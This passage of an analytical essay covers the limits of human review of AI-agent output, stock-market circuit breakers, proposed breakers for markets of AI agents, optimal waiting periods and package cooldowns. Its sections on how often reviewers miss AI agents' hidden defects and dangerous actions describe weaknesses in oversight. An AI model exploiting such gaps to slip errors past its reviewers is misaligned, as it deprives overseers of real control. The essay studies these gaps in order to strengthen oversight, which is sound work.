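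Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference overstates the extra time they spent looking for it. Beginner programmers fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's worry, because heavy use of an agent gives people little practice in the programming skills that help them catch its mistakes.

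A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In other tasks, the checks failed and a comment explained why. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after such a task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks in each position varied between participants, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

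The amount of human review needed also depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed human review for 39.2 percent of its work and the other for 29.6 percent. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many reviewers a system will need.

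### Protection or false assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from research on human judgement that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that requiring human review can therefore make matters worse by giving false assurance. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green proposes that agencies justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

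Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger particular to AI. Companies commonly train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce a model's mistakes. They want to improve conditions for reviewers rather than rely on them less, and they propose deliberate pauses at important decisions, staff rotation, training in recognising fatigue, and regular work without the AI so that people keep their skills.

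The case for human review as protection is that even imperfect reviewers catch some errors and may know things the software doesn't, such as what the user wanted. Yan's participants blocked more than half of the excess actions when each action needed their approval, and the spreadsheet users caught errors that would otherwise have remained. Green's objection applies even to useful reviewers, whenever an organisation takes a risk it would have refused had it known how much they miss.

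On the present evidence, Green is right about people who approve long streams of routine commands. An operator who expects such a person to catch most dangerous actions will be badly wrong. The case for human review is much stronger when decisions are few, written in plain language and reversible for long enough that the reviewer can think them over, as with plans and unreleased code. But even in those conditions, the reviewers missed most of the hidden defects.

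An operator can test its own reviewers by mixing harmless imitations of dangerous requests in with the real requests, as Anthropic did. About thirty imitations would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 14 percent from one who catches 60 percent. Airport security scanners similarly add an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag from time to time, both to measure how many the screeners miss and to give them something to find.

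## What stock market halts have done

American stock exchanges use automatic rules to block bad trades and sometimes to halt trading in one stock or the whole market. They also record the time and price of every order, so researchers can study these halts far more closely than they can study emergency stops in factories.

### A fast band backed by a slow halt

The first automatic halts for single US stocks followed the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. If a stock moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. According to Moise (2023), large stocks were halted too often, erroneous trades could trigger a halt, and the auctions that restarted trading worked poorly. From 2013, the exchanges replaced these halts with the limit-up/limit-down (LULD) rule, which immediately blocks a trade at an outlying price and halts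 trading in the stock only if the problem lasts.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) illustrates the rule with a share whose reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, is 25 dollars. If the company is large, the share can trade only within a band of 5 percent on each side of that price, from 23.75 to 26.25 dollars. If the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to 23.75, the share enters a "limit state". If buyers don't take up the offer and the seller doesn't withdraw it within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses on every exchange for five minutes. The same applies at the top of the band when a buyer bids 26.25. The band is 10 percent for smaller companies' shares and 20 percent for shares priced between 75 cents and three dollars.

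Because the band follows the price, it limits how fast a share can fall but not how far. A share that falls steadily by 1 percent a minute stays less than 4 percent below its reference price, so it could lose 45 percent in an hour without touching the band. Even a slow decline can trigger a market-wide halt, because those halts depend on how far the market has fallen since the previous day's close.

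In 2025, US securities entered 97,195 limit states and 10,763 trading pauses, which suggests that about 89 percent of limit states ended without a pause. The committee calculated this rate from the two totals, without following each limit state to its end. A security may enter several limit states during one bout of trouble before it pauses, so the proportion of bouts that end in a pause could be well above 11 percent. A limit state also ends when a seller withdraws the offer, even if normal trading has not resumed. Nobody knows how many of the other 86,000 limit states would have led to damaging trades without the band.

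A system can block an action immediately and decide later whether to halt. Because the band works at once, the exchanges can wait 15 seconds for the market to sort itself out. If every limit state had led straight to a five-minute pause, the pauses would have totaled about 8,100 hours, counting each security separately. The actual pauses, at five minutes each, totaled about 900 hours out of roughly 17.5 million hours of scheduled trading. On average, then, pauses block a tiny share of trading time, although they happen when people most want to trade.

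The 15-second wait works best when somebody is ready to trade. In 2025, large companies had about one pause for every 50 limit states, while smaller companies with shares priced at three dollars or more had about one for every eight, probably because fewer buyers and sellers are watching. Pauses also cluster at the start of the day, when traders have few recent prices to go by. About 17 percent occurred in the first 15 minutes, which make up less than 4 percent of trading hours.

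### Whether a pause calms trading

Exchanges pause trading in a stock because its price is already swinging, so it will usually be more volatile than other stocks afterwards, whatever effect the pause has. To measure that effect, researchers have to estimate how the stock would have traded without the pause.

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017 working paper, published in a journal in 2019) compares 195 five-minute pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between 2010 and 2014 with similar price moves from before the pause rules existed. These were 1,755 occasions in 2009 and early 2010 when the same stocks moved by more than 5 percent in five minutes. After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as after a comparable move without one, and it stayed higher for about half an hour. The spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, was about 20 percent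 wider for the next hour, making trades more expensive.

The pauses helped prices settle after sharp rises. Without a pause, the price stayed below its eventual level for nearly four minutes. During a pause, the exchange keeps accepting orders but does not execute them, and the price implied by those orders was accurate within a minute. After sharp falls, prices were already accurate without a pause. Hautsch and Horvath therefore suggest that shorter pauses might work just as well. However, this test left out 37 of the 195 pauses because the price had not settled within an hour.

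*Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) found that pauses on the Tokyo Stock Exchange made trading calmer. The study covered the 500 most valuable companies from 2014 to 2021, using data from the exchange's parent group, which also published the paper. Most of these pauses delay a share's morning opening because the waiting orders imply too large a jump from the previous close.

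The Tokyo Stock Exchange pauses trading in a share when its price jumps by more than a set number of yen. If the limit is 30 yen for all shares priced between 1,000 and 1,500 yen, a share at 1,050 yen pauses after a move of 2.9 percent and one at 1,450 yen after 2.1 percent. If the same news moves both shares by 2.5 percent, only the second pauses. Kasahara and Yamada used such differences to separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the news. They estimated that a pause reduced volatility over the next half hour by about 31 percent and also narrowed the spread. Simply comparing paused and unpaused shares would have suggested that pauses increase volatility.

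Toyota's opening on 13 March 2020 shows how a pause can help. The shares had closed at 6,309 yen the day before, and the orders waiting at nine o'clock implied an opening price of 5,850 yen. The exchange delayed the opening and widened the permitted price range every three minutes. New orders raised the price, and trading began at 9:09 at 5,926 yen. Across all the morning pauses, about 14 percent of the initial price move reversed before trading started, mainly because traders placed new orders against it. The calming effect was weaker after price falls, in shares that were already volatile and on days when the whole market moved sharply, which is when a regulator would most want a pause to work.

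The two studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Hautsch and Horvath compare a market with pauses to one without them, so their result includes any change in behaviour the rule itself causes. Every share in Tokyo was subject to the rule, so Kasahara and Yamada measure only the effect of an individual pause. Traders might become nervous when a pause looks likely and still calm down once it happens. That could explain the extra volatility Hautsch and Horvath found before American pauses, but it explains the doubling afterwards less easily.

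The pauses also differed in trigger and length. The American ones followed price moves of 5 or 10 percent and lasted a fixed five minutes. Tokyo's usually followed a gap of 1.5 to 3 percent in a large company's shares. They could end as soon as buyers and sellers reached a permitted price, and half were over within about three minutes.

The American comparison may also exaggerate the harm. Under the original rule, a stock paused only after moving 10 percent, but the comparison group includes all moves above 5 percent, and larger moves probably bring more volatility with or without a pause. Even so, the American pauses more closely resemble an emergency stop in the middle of operation, and they give little reason to expect calm afterwards. Tokyo's experience supports the narrower claim that a short delay helps when orders can build up during it and somebody is willing to take the other side.

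A rule can also prevent harm without making trading calmer. If a price plunges and quickly recovers, anyone who sold at the bottom has lost money for no good reason. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* (Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, 2017) found that such large reversals were less frequent under the bands than before single stocks had any limits. Other things also changed between those periods, so the bands may not explain the whole decline. In the paper's comparison of the bands with the simple halts of 2010, the result depended on the method used.

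Pausing one stock may protect others. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, studied halts in the summer of 2011 and concluded that they can make the whole market more stable when prices are falling. Hautsch and Horvath also found that paused stocks moved less closely with the market afterwards. Both findings fit the idea that a halt weakens the links between stocks, even if it does little for the halted stock.

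### A safeguard that set off other halts

On 24 August 2015, US share prices opened sharply lower and trading halted 1,278 times, compared with an average of 43 times a day in 2025. According to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, more than 80 percent of the halts involved exchange-traded products. Most of these are funds that hold many companies' shares and are themselves traded on an exchange.

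Another safeguard was partly to blame. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, found that nearly half of the shares the funds held opened late on the New York Stock Exchange because of measures meant to prevent a catastrophic sell-off. Without those prices, traders could not tell what the funds were worth. Fund prices fell rapidly, hit their bands and set off the pauses. Late openings in New York cannot be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq-listed shares was also extremely volatile.

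The pauses then hindered the traders who normally correct a fund's price by buying it when it becomes too cheap and selling the shares it holds. That trade is risky if either side might be halted. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reported that some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Safeguards that each made sense for the shares they covered had combined to produce the kind of unplanned interaction that worried Perrow.

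A small change to the rule later removed most pauses. The band needs a reference price when trading opens, but in some securities nobody trades in the opening auction. The old rule then used the midpoint between the opening bid and offer, which can be far apart. Suppose a fund closed at 25 dollars and opens the next day with a bid of 15 and an offer of 27. The midpoint is 21, so a 10 percent band has an upper limit of 23.10 and blocks trades at the previous day's close. The SEC notes that Amendment 10 makes that close the reference price in such cases.

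Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan* that the frequency of pauses fell by more than 75 percent after the change. The drop was largest in smaller securities and in the first half hour of trading, where a bad opening reference price would do the most damage. The amendment therefore probably caused much of the drop, and many of the earlier pauses were probably spurious. The width of the price band had not changed, so the fault lay in the reference price around which the band was set.

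### Halting a whole market

China introduced market-wide halts on 1 January 2016 and suspended them a week later. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5 percent from its previous close, all trading stopped for 15 minutes. A move of 7 percent closed the market for the day.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5 percent threshold at 1:12 in the afternoon. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, it was down 7 percent and the market closed. On 7 January, it was down 5 percent at 9:42 in the morning and 7 percent at 9:58, about a minute after the restart. In four days the market lost more than 10 percent of its value and was shut for about five and a half of its sixteen scheduled hours.

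The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who returned after the 15-minute halt knew that a small further fall would stop them from selling until the next day. The market had reasons to fall other than the rule, which many commentators blamed for the panic. The central bank lowered the official value of the yuan on 7 January, and a ban on share sales by large investors was due to expire on 8 January.

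The American thresholds are further apart. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 percent, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. Trading halted four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
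|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges reviewed their own rule in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), with advice from large trading and investment firms. They concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Combined, the opening and reopening auctions were about as large as opening auctions in January, so the halts did not drive traders away.

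The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker. Share prices became steadier after the halts, but only as steady as on other turbulent days that spring. Only exchange-traded products became roughly as steady as they had been in January, although the report's summary does not limit the claim to them. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, and volatility normally subsides during the morning. The exchanges had no similar crash without halts for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the improvement the halts had caused.

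Stopping the linked options and futures markets at the same time as the stock market proved harder than stopping share trading alone. About 5,000 options trades reached the options markets' reporting system after the halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them. The main futures exchange did not receive the stock market's automatic signal, so its staff heard each halt announced on a conference call and stopped trading by hand, about a minute late. By then, traders had exchanged about 4,400 contracts, which remained valid. On 16 March, the halt came one second after the opening bell, before most shares in the index had opened.

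After the crash, the futures exchange arranged for index futures to reopen five minutes before shares when a halt ends. Stock traders can then get some idea of what the market is worth from futures prices before they trade. This fits Magnani and Munro's finding that a halt helps most when people can learn something during it.

### Looking for the magnet effect

Economists have tested for decades for a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear a halt speed up the fall that triggers it. The results are mixed: Jian and colleagues cite three studies of other markets that found no such effect and a larger number that did. Most of these studies concern limits on single stocks, because market-wide halts are rare.

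Jian and colleagues looked for the effect in China's four days of halts, using minute-by-minute index futures prices. As the index approached the 5 percent threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, but further falls did not, and ordinary volatility did not rise. Distance from the threshold made no difference in an earlier period when the index moved far enough to trigger a halt but no rule was in force. Traders also became more eager to trade as a halt drew near, while the number of standing offers stayed about the same.

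This is suggestive, but it rests on very few events. Prices of the main futures contract jumped only 10 times in the 624 minutes studied. The study also excludes everything that happened after the first halt on each day, so it does not cover the rush from 5 to 7 percent, which convinced many people that the rule had backfired.

Other data suggest a magnet effect. Hautsch and Horvath found that volatility was higher in the half hour before a pause than before similar price moves when the rule did not apply. Chen and colleagues' equilibrium model predicts the effect, and they report that market data support it.

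Traders may also exploit a limit for profit. *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) studied Shenzhen, where most shares may not move more than 10 percent in a day. It found that large investors tend to buy a share on the day it reaches its upper limit and sell it the next day. The more they buy, the more the price later falls back. In VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, the researchers argue that this buying speeds up the rise towards the limit, an explanation that doesn't depend on traders fearing they will be unable to trade.

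The exchanges found no sign of a magnet effect in March 2020. They point out that each time the index fell past 7 percent, it stopped at various levels short of 13. On 16 March it came within one percentage point of the 13 percent threshold, and on 11 March it fell 6.07 percent and then recovered. In 2016, an advisory subcommittee had cited China's experience as a reason to raise the 7 percent threshold to 10. The only member of that subcommittee who also took part in the review of the 2020 events agreed afterwards that there was no need.

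But where prices stop is a poor test of how fast they approach a threshold. On three of the four days, futures had hit their own limit overnight and shares fell 7 percent within minutes of opening, so traders had little time to rush. Only 18 March is a real test, because the market fell for about two hours before the halt. In the last minutes before that halt, buyers and sellers of most kinds of shares offered to trade about as much at the best prices as they had in January. This counts against the idea that traders were withdrawing in fear of a halt, though it comes from a single day.

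Kasahara and Yamada found no magnet effect in Tokyo either, but most of the pauses they studied occurred at the opening, when rushing doesn't get a trade done sooner. A modest magnet effect probably exists near some thresholds during continuous trading, but none of these studies shows how many extra halts it has caused.

### Breakers for markets of AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) that AI agents should deal with one another inside controlled markets. Their suggested safeguards include tiered circuit breakers, which respond more strongly as a disturbance grows. They have not tested this design on a working market.

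The lowest tier could work like the American bands. Suppose agents buy computing time from one another at about two dollars an hour. The platform could refuse any purchase above 2.20 dollars and let all other trading continue. If bids stayed at that limit for several seconds, it could pause trading in computing time while agents went on buying other things. The pause can come seconds later even if agents act within milliseconds, because the band has already blocked the extreme purchases. The platform would also need a cap on total spending, since a band that follows recent prices would let them climb slowly to any level. China's experience is a reason to set the tiers far apart.

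Stock exchanges have three things that a market of agents would usually lack. One is a single venue, or several that halt together. US shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, but these pool their price data and apply the same halts. Agents can make deals through websites, private messages and many payment services. If one platform halts, they may move to another, as traders do in Subrahmanyam's model of a large market and a smaller one. A company that ran all the agents and their only payment system could prevent this, but no company has that control on the open internet.

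A price band also needs a reference price. Shares in a company are interchangeable, so an average of recent trades can provide one. An agent that sells translations and another that books flights have no price in common, and even two translations may differ in length and difficulty. An operator could watch total spending or the number of deals instead, but these also rise on an ordinary busy day. Where there is a common price, agents with the same owner might shift it by trading with each other. The drop in pauses after Amendment 10 shows how much a price band depends on getting the reference price right.

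Finally, an exchange has an orderly way to restart. Orders collect during a pause, and an auction then finds one price at which many of them can trade. In Tokyo, this build-up of orders calmed the market. Halted agents may instead have half-finished negotiations, expired offers and repeated requests. If a platform restarted all its agents at once, this backlog could overload it, just as retries overload a web service. The platform could discard old requests and then readmit agents in small groups, but each agent would still have to find out which of its deals had gone through. An auction could restart trade in a standard product such as computing time, but it cannot settle a half-finished negotiation over custom work.

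## Waiting periods and spare capacity: benefit and price

A trading halt starts after prices have moved. An operator can also build in slack beforehand, by waiting a while before installing each new software release or by keeping reviewers partly idle so that they can absorb a surge of work. Both have drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong, so the operator has to decide how much slack to build in.

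### How long to wait

Suppose a company is about to install an update that contains a hidden fault with probability *p*, and the fault would cost it *L*. Other people are already using or inspecting the update, and they find faults at a constant rate *μ*. After a wait of *w* hours, a fault that exists is still unknown with probability *e^(−μw)*. If each hour of waiting costs *c*, the expected total is

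cost = c·w + L·p·e^(−μw)

Another hour is worth waiting as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than *c*. The expected loss falls at a rate of *Lpμ·e^(−μw)*, and setting this equal to *c* gives the best wait:

w = ln(L·p·μ / c) / μ

If a loss of 1 million dollars has a probability of 0.001, somebody finds the fault after 12 hours on average, and delay costs 5 dollars an hour, the best wait is about 34 hours. This wait cuts the expected loss from 1,000 dollars to about 60 dollars and costs about 169 dollars in delay.

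Because of the logarithm, a loss ten times as large adds only 28 hours to the best wait, so a rough guess at *L* is good enough. The speed of discovery matters more. If faults took 74 hours to surface on average, the best wait would also be 74 hours. If they took longer, the best wait would be shorter again, because each hour of delay would expose so few faults, and at an average of 200 hours the company should install the update at once. Waiting also does nothing about faults that never surface. If one fault in five never does, the best wait is still about 31 hours, but the expected loss stays at 260 dollars.

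Software testing has a similar formula. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) reports that Goel and Okumoto chose a release date by weighing the cost of further testing against the extra cost of fixing a fault after release. In their solution, too, the best choice is not to test at all when delay is expensive enough.

Real faults don't surface at a constant rate. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) examined 112 security patches and found that vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of them. Half of the problems came to light within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days because a few took much longer, one of them 500 days. With a constant rate and the same average, the halfway point would have been 44 days. When discovery starts fast and then slows, the formula no longer holds,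 but the company should still stop waiting once another day is likely to expose too little to justify the delay. Beattie and colleagues suggested waiting ten or thirty days, the points at which discovery slowed in their data, but conceded that, with so few faulty patches, the slowdowns could be due to chance.

Waiting to install a security patch also increases the risk of a break-in, because the hole stays open and more attackers learn about it. Beattie and colleagues therefore advised installing a patch when the expected cost of a bad patch has fallen to the expected cost of a break-in. This rule is simple but only approximate, because the total cost is lowest when one cost is falling as fast as the other is rising, which may not be when the two are equal. The difference can be small. In the earlier example, the rule gives a wait of 25 hours and a total cost of 250 dollars, compared with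 229 dollars for the best wait.

### Idle time for reviewers

Reviewers need slack because work arrives unevenly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) says that human review of AI output requires at least that the number of outputs multiplied by the time per review not exceed the time reviewers have. It uses evidence from patent offices to show what happens otherwise. When a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

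Meeting that condition exactly still leaves a very long queue. A formula that John Kingman published in 1961 approximates how long an item waits before a single reviewer starts on it:

mean wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) · (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 · τ

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *τ* is the average review time. The terms *cₐ* and *cₛ* measure how irregular the arrivals and the review times are, each as a standard deviation divided by its mean. Both equal one in a standard model of random arrivals and variable tasks. The table uses that value and six-minute reviews.

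| Share of time busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 114 minutes |
| 99% | 9.9 hours |

Going from 80 to 95 percent gets 19 percent more work out of the reviewer and makes everything wait almost five times as long.

The operator can choose the amount of spare capacity in the same way as the length of a wait. Suppose each unit of capacity, enough for one more review an hour, costs *k* dollars an hour, and each unfinished item costs *h* dollars an hour. If *λ* items arrive per hour, then with the same variability the cheapest amount of spare capacity is

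√(h·λ / k)

A reviewer who earns 60 dollars an hour and handles ten items an hour costs 6 dollars per item. If 9.5 items arrive each hour and each hour of delay costs 5 dollars per item, the operator should have capacity for about 12.3 items an hour, which keeps reviewers busy 77 percent of the time. The total cost is then about 91 dollars an hour, compared with 155 dollars at 95 percent. The best amount of spare capacity grows only with the square root of the load, so large operations can run closer to full. At four times the load, reviewers should be busy 87 percent of the time. Sharing one queue among ten reviewers also cuts the mean wait at 95 percent to about ten minutes, from 114 minutes for a single reviewer.

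AI assistance can lengthen the queue even when it saves time. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) compare doing a task by hand, which takes an hour, with reviewing an AI draft, which takes half an hour. In 15 percent of the drafts, reviewers miss an error that later takes more than two hours to repair on average. The AI route averages only 51 minutes of human time per task, but that time varies far more. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the average wait only when a team working by hand would be busy more than about 76 percent of the time.

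Congestion also makes it rational to check less. In the same model, the best time to spend on a draft is

r = ln(K·π·κ / θ) / κ

where *K* is the loss from an error that escapes, *π* is the chance that the draft contains one, *κ* is how quickly review removes the risk, and *θ* is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time. This is the waiting-period formula with different letters. As the queue grows, an hour spent on one draft delays more of the others, so *θ* rises and reviewers should skip more drafts. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common, the chance of error at which a check was worthwhile rose from about 11 percent to about 33 percent. A busy team would thus wave through drafts that it would have checked on a quiet day, without anybody being careless.

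Spare capacity can also disappear quickly if output keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that hiring and training raise review capacity more slowly than AI-assisted output can grow. If output doubles in a year and capacity rises by 10 percent, a review team that was busy half the time will be busy 91 percent of the time, and the mean wait will rise from six minutes to nearly an hour.

### Letting new software age

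The best records of deliberate waiting come from software packages, the ready-made components programmers use to build most programs. A package published on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, or PyPI, its counterpart for Python, is available worldwide within seconds. Update bots may then install it before anyone has looked at it. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can reach thousands of projects this way.

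In November 2025 the engineer William Woodruff proposed that everybody refuse a release until it has been public for a set time, a practice known as a cooldown. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined had a window of opportunity shorter than a week. Woodruff calculated that a 14-day wait would have prevented all but one. The sample is small, and it probably makes discovery look faster than it is because it can include only attacks that somebody eventually noticed.

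The npm worm of September 2025, known as Shai-Hulud, shows why the delay matters for anything that spreads by itself. It stole passwords and access keys from the machines it reached and used them to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages. Within three days it had infected more than 500 versions of over 200 packages. A second wave in November infected more than 1,000 versions in about a day. Such a worm reaches new machines only when someone installs a new release. If everyone waited a week before installing, each step would take at least a week, giving the registry ample time to delete the infected versions.

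Attackers also hit well-known packages in 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* that LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to language models, was attacked on 24 March. A week later, an attacker published versions of axios, a very popular JavaScript package, that installed software for controlling the victim's computer remotely. ReversingLabs quotes Waseem Ahmed of Secure.com as saying that axios "was flagged in about three hours" and that registries revoked most of the Red Hat packages hit by the Miasma worm within hours. Datadog estimates that even a one-day wait would have blocked the malicious axios versions. These companies sell security products, but their account fits Woodruff's earlier cases.

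Current tools wait for very different lengths of time. Nesbitt lists a two-hour delay on automatic extension updates in Microsoft's VS Code editor, three days by default in GitHub's update bot Dependabot, and a fixed 21 days for automatic upgrades from the security company Snyk. Two hours would have been too short for an attack like the one on axios, but three days would have been plenty. Longer waits help with attacks that take longer to discover, though no practical wait is long enough for the slowest discoveries. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious packages from a campaign that began in August 2023 and was still being reported in October 2026.

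Waiting periods seem to cause most users little inconvenience. In *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, Jurković (2026) counted 71 refused downloads in the first twelve days. The ones Jurković checked were all normal releases, blocked unnecessarily, but each refusal did little harm if an older version did the job. When the security company Semgrep introduced a one-week wait, it had to exempt its own internal packages and those from a registry that did not record upload times, according to its *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026). Developers could also exempt a package themselves.

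*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted a Dependabot waiting period by the end of April 2026, most often of seven days. None of the 135 had abandoned it entirely, which suggests the delay is tolerable, although many had used it for only a month or two.

Waiting periods are hardest to apply to urgent fixes. Dependabot lets security updates skip the wait, because known flaws would otherwise go unpatched for days longer. But the pseudonymous blogger insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, points out that an attacker who controls a package could report a flaw in the previous version so that users rush to install the malicious one. Each exemption meant to reduce the harm from waiting thus gives attackers another way to avoid the wait. Requiring a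 person to approve urgent fixes would prevent some of these attacks but delay real fixes.

### If everyone waits

A company that waits for others to find the faults in a release depends on those people installing it first. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that cooldowns turn anyone without one into an unpaid tester who gets hacked for everyone else's benefit. Beattie and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it.

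The usual reply is that automated scanners inspect new packages without installing them in real projects, and security firms have a strong incentive to find attacks first. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the discovery comes from scanners. Suppose faults are found after 12 hours on average when everyone installs immediately, and the rate at which users find them falls in proportion to the number who do so. If users find everything and 90 percent of them start waiting, the average rises to five days, and a quarter of the faults are still hidden after a week. If scanners account for half of the original discovery rate, then with the same share of users waiting, the average rises to only 22 hours, and fewer than one fault in two thousand is still hidden after a week. Even if every user waited, the scanners alone would miss only about one in a thousand in that time.

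That calculation assumes that scanners and users can find the same faults. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) explains that scanning is difficult because harmless and malicious packages make the same requests of the operating system, such as opening a network connection or starting another program, so a scanner has to infer what the code is for. insanitybit also argues that nobody knows how well cooldowns would work once attackers expected them, because every measured window comes from a period when most targets updated quickly. An attacker could write code that stays dormant for ten days, which would defeat anyone relying on early victims to reveal the attack, but not a scanner that reads the code.

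The reply is weakest for ordinary mistakes, because a malware scanner is not designed to detect that an update rounds invoices wrongly. Somebody has to run the update to find that kind of error, and it is sensible for the operator to choose who runs it first by releasing it gradually.

Organised volunteers could help find malicious releases. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) suggests that the maintainers of a few central packages could keep their dependencies at fixed versions and promptly review each update, which would help expose malicious releases early. Paterson proposes building the wait into the registry itself. Each new release would enter a public queue, where scanners and willing testers could examine it and its maintainers would receive a notice, before anyone could install it normally. The Debian operating system has long done something similar, holding packages for two to ten days before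 they enter its testing version. Paterson wants the same treatment for the instruction files that AI agents download from one another, since an agent may act on a text file much as a computer runs a program.

A central queue protects people who never configure anything, including a developer who installs one package by hand. It also notifies a maintainer whose password has been stolen, which private waiting cannot do. But it delays every release for everyone, so the registry has to judge which fixes are urgent. The queue also depends entirely on scanners, reviewers and volunteers to find the faults. The trade-off seems reasonable for malicious code.

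### Speed bumps in markets

Securities exchanges have experimented with much shorter delays. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. That is far too short for a person to do anything, but it gives IEX time to update customers' orders whose price follows the best price across all markets. Without the coil, a fast trader could trade against these orders after that price changed elsewhere but before IEX had updated them. IEX receives outside prices without the delay, so it can update the orders first.

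The delay helps because the exchange's own updates are exempt from it. If the exchange delayed every message equally, the fastest trader would still arrive first, 350 microseconds later. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges instead collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and execute them together at a single price. Orders that arrived within the same interval would count as simultaneous, so traders would have to compete on price. Their data showed that gaps between the prices of a leading futures contract and a matching fund typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Traders were closing the gaps much faster, but the profit available per gap had hardly changed despite their spending on speed.

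Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, measured what these races cost using the messages sent to an exchange. These messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel, whereas ordinary exchange data show only the winner. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. The most common race length was 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms made up more than 80 percent of the wins and losses.

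The average race was worth only half of the smallest permitted price step, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races act like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 pence on a 10,000-pound trade. Market designs that removed races would reduce the cost of immediate trading by 17 percent. Across the world's stock markets, about 5 billion dollars a year is at stake. A little slack here would probably do society almost no harm, because hardly anyone except the winner benefits when prices adjust a few microseconds sooner.

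A delay can also favour some traders over others. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders by one to three milliseconds, but exempted certain orders that add new offers to the market. Fast firms could see a large order trading on other exchanges and withdraw their offers on Alpha before the rest of that order arrived. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf concluded that this raised those firms' profits and made trading costlier elsewhere. But researchers at the Bank of Canada found no effect on trading costs across the whole market. Anyone who adds a delay to a market of AI agents would also have to choose whose messages to exempt.

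### Why slack wears away

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied 264 departments of two multinational companies and found that departments with moderate slack innovated the most. They measured slack by asking managers how badly output would suffer if the department lost a tenth of its staff time or budget. They argue that spare resources let people experiment, but also make them less strict about dropping bad projects.

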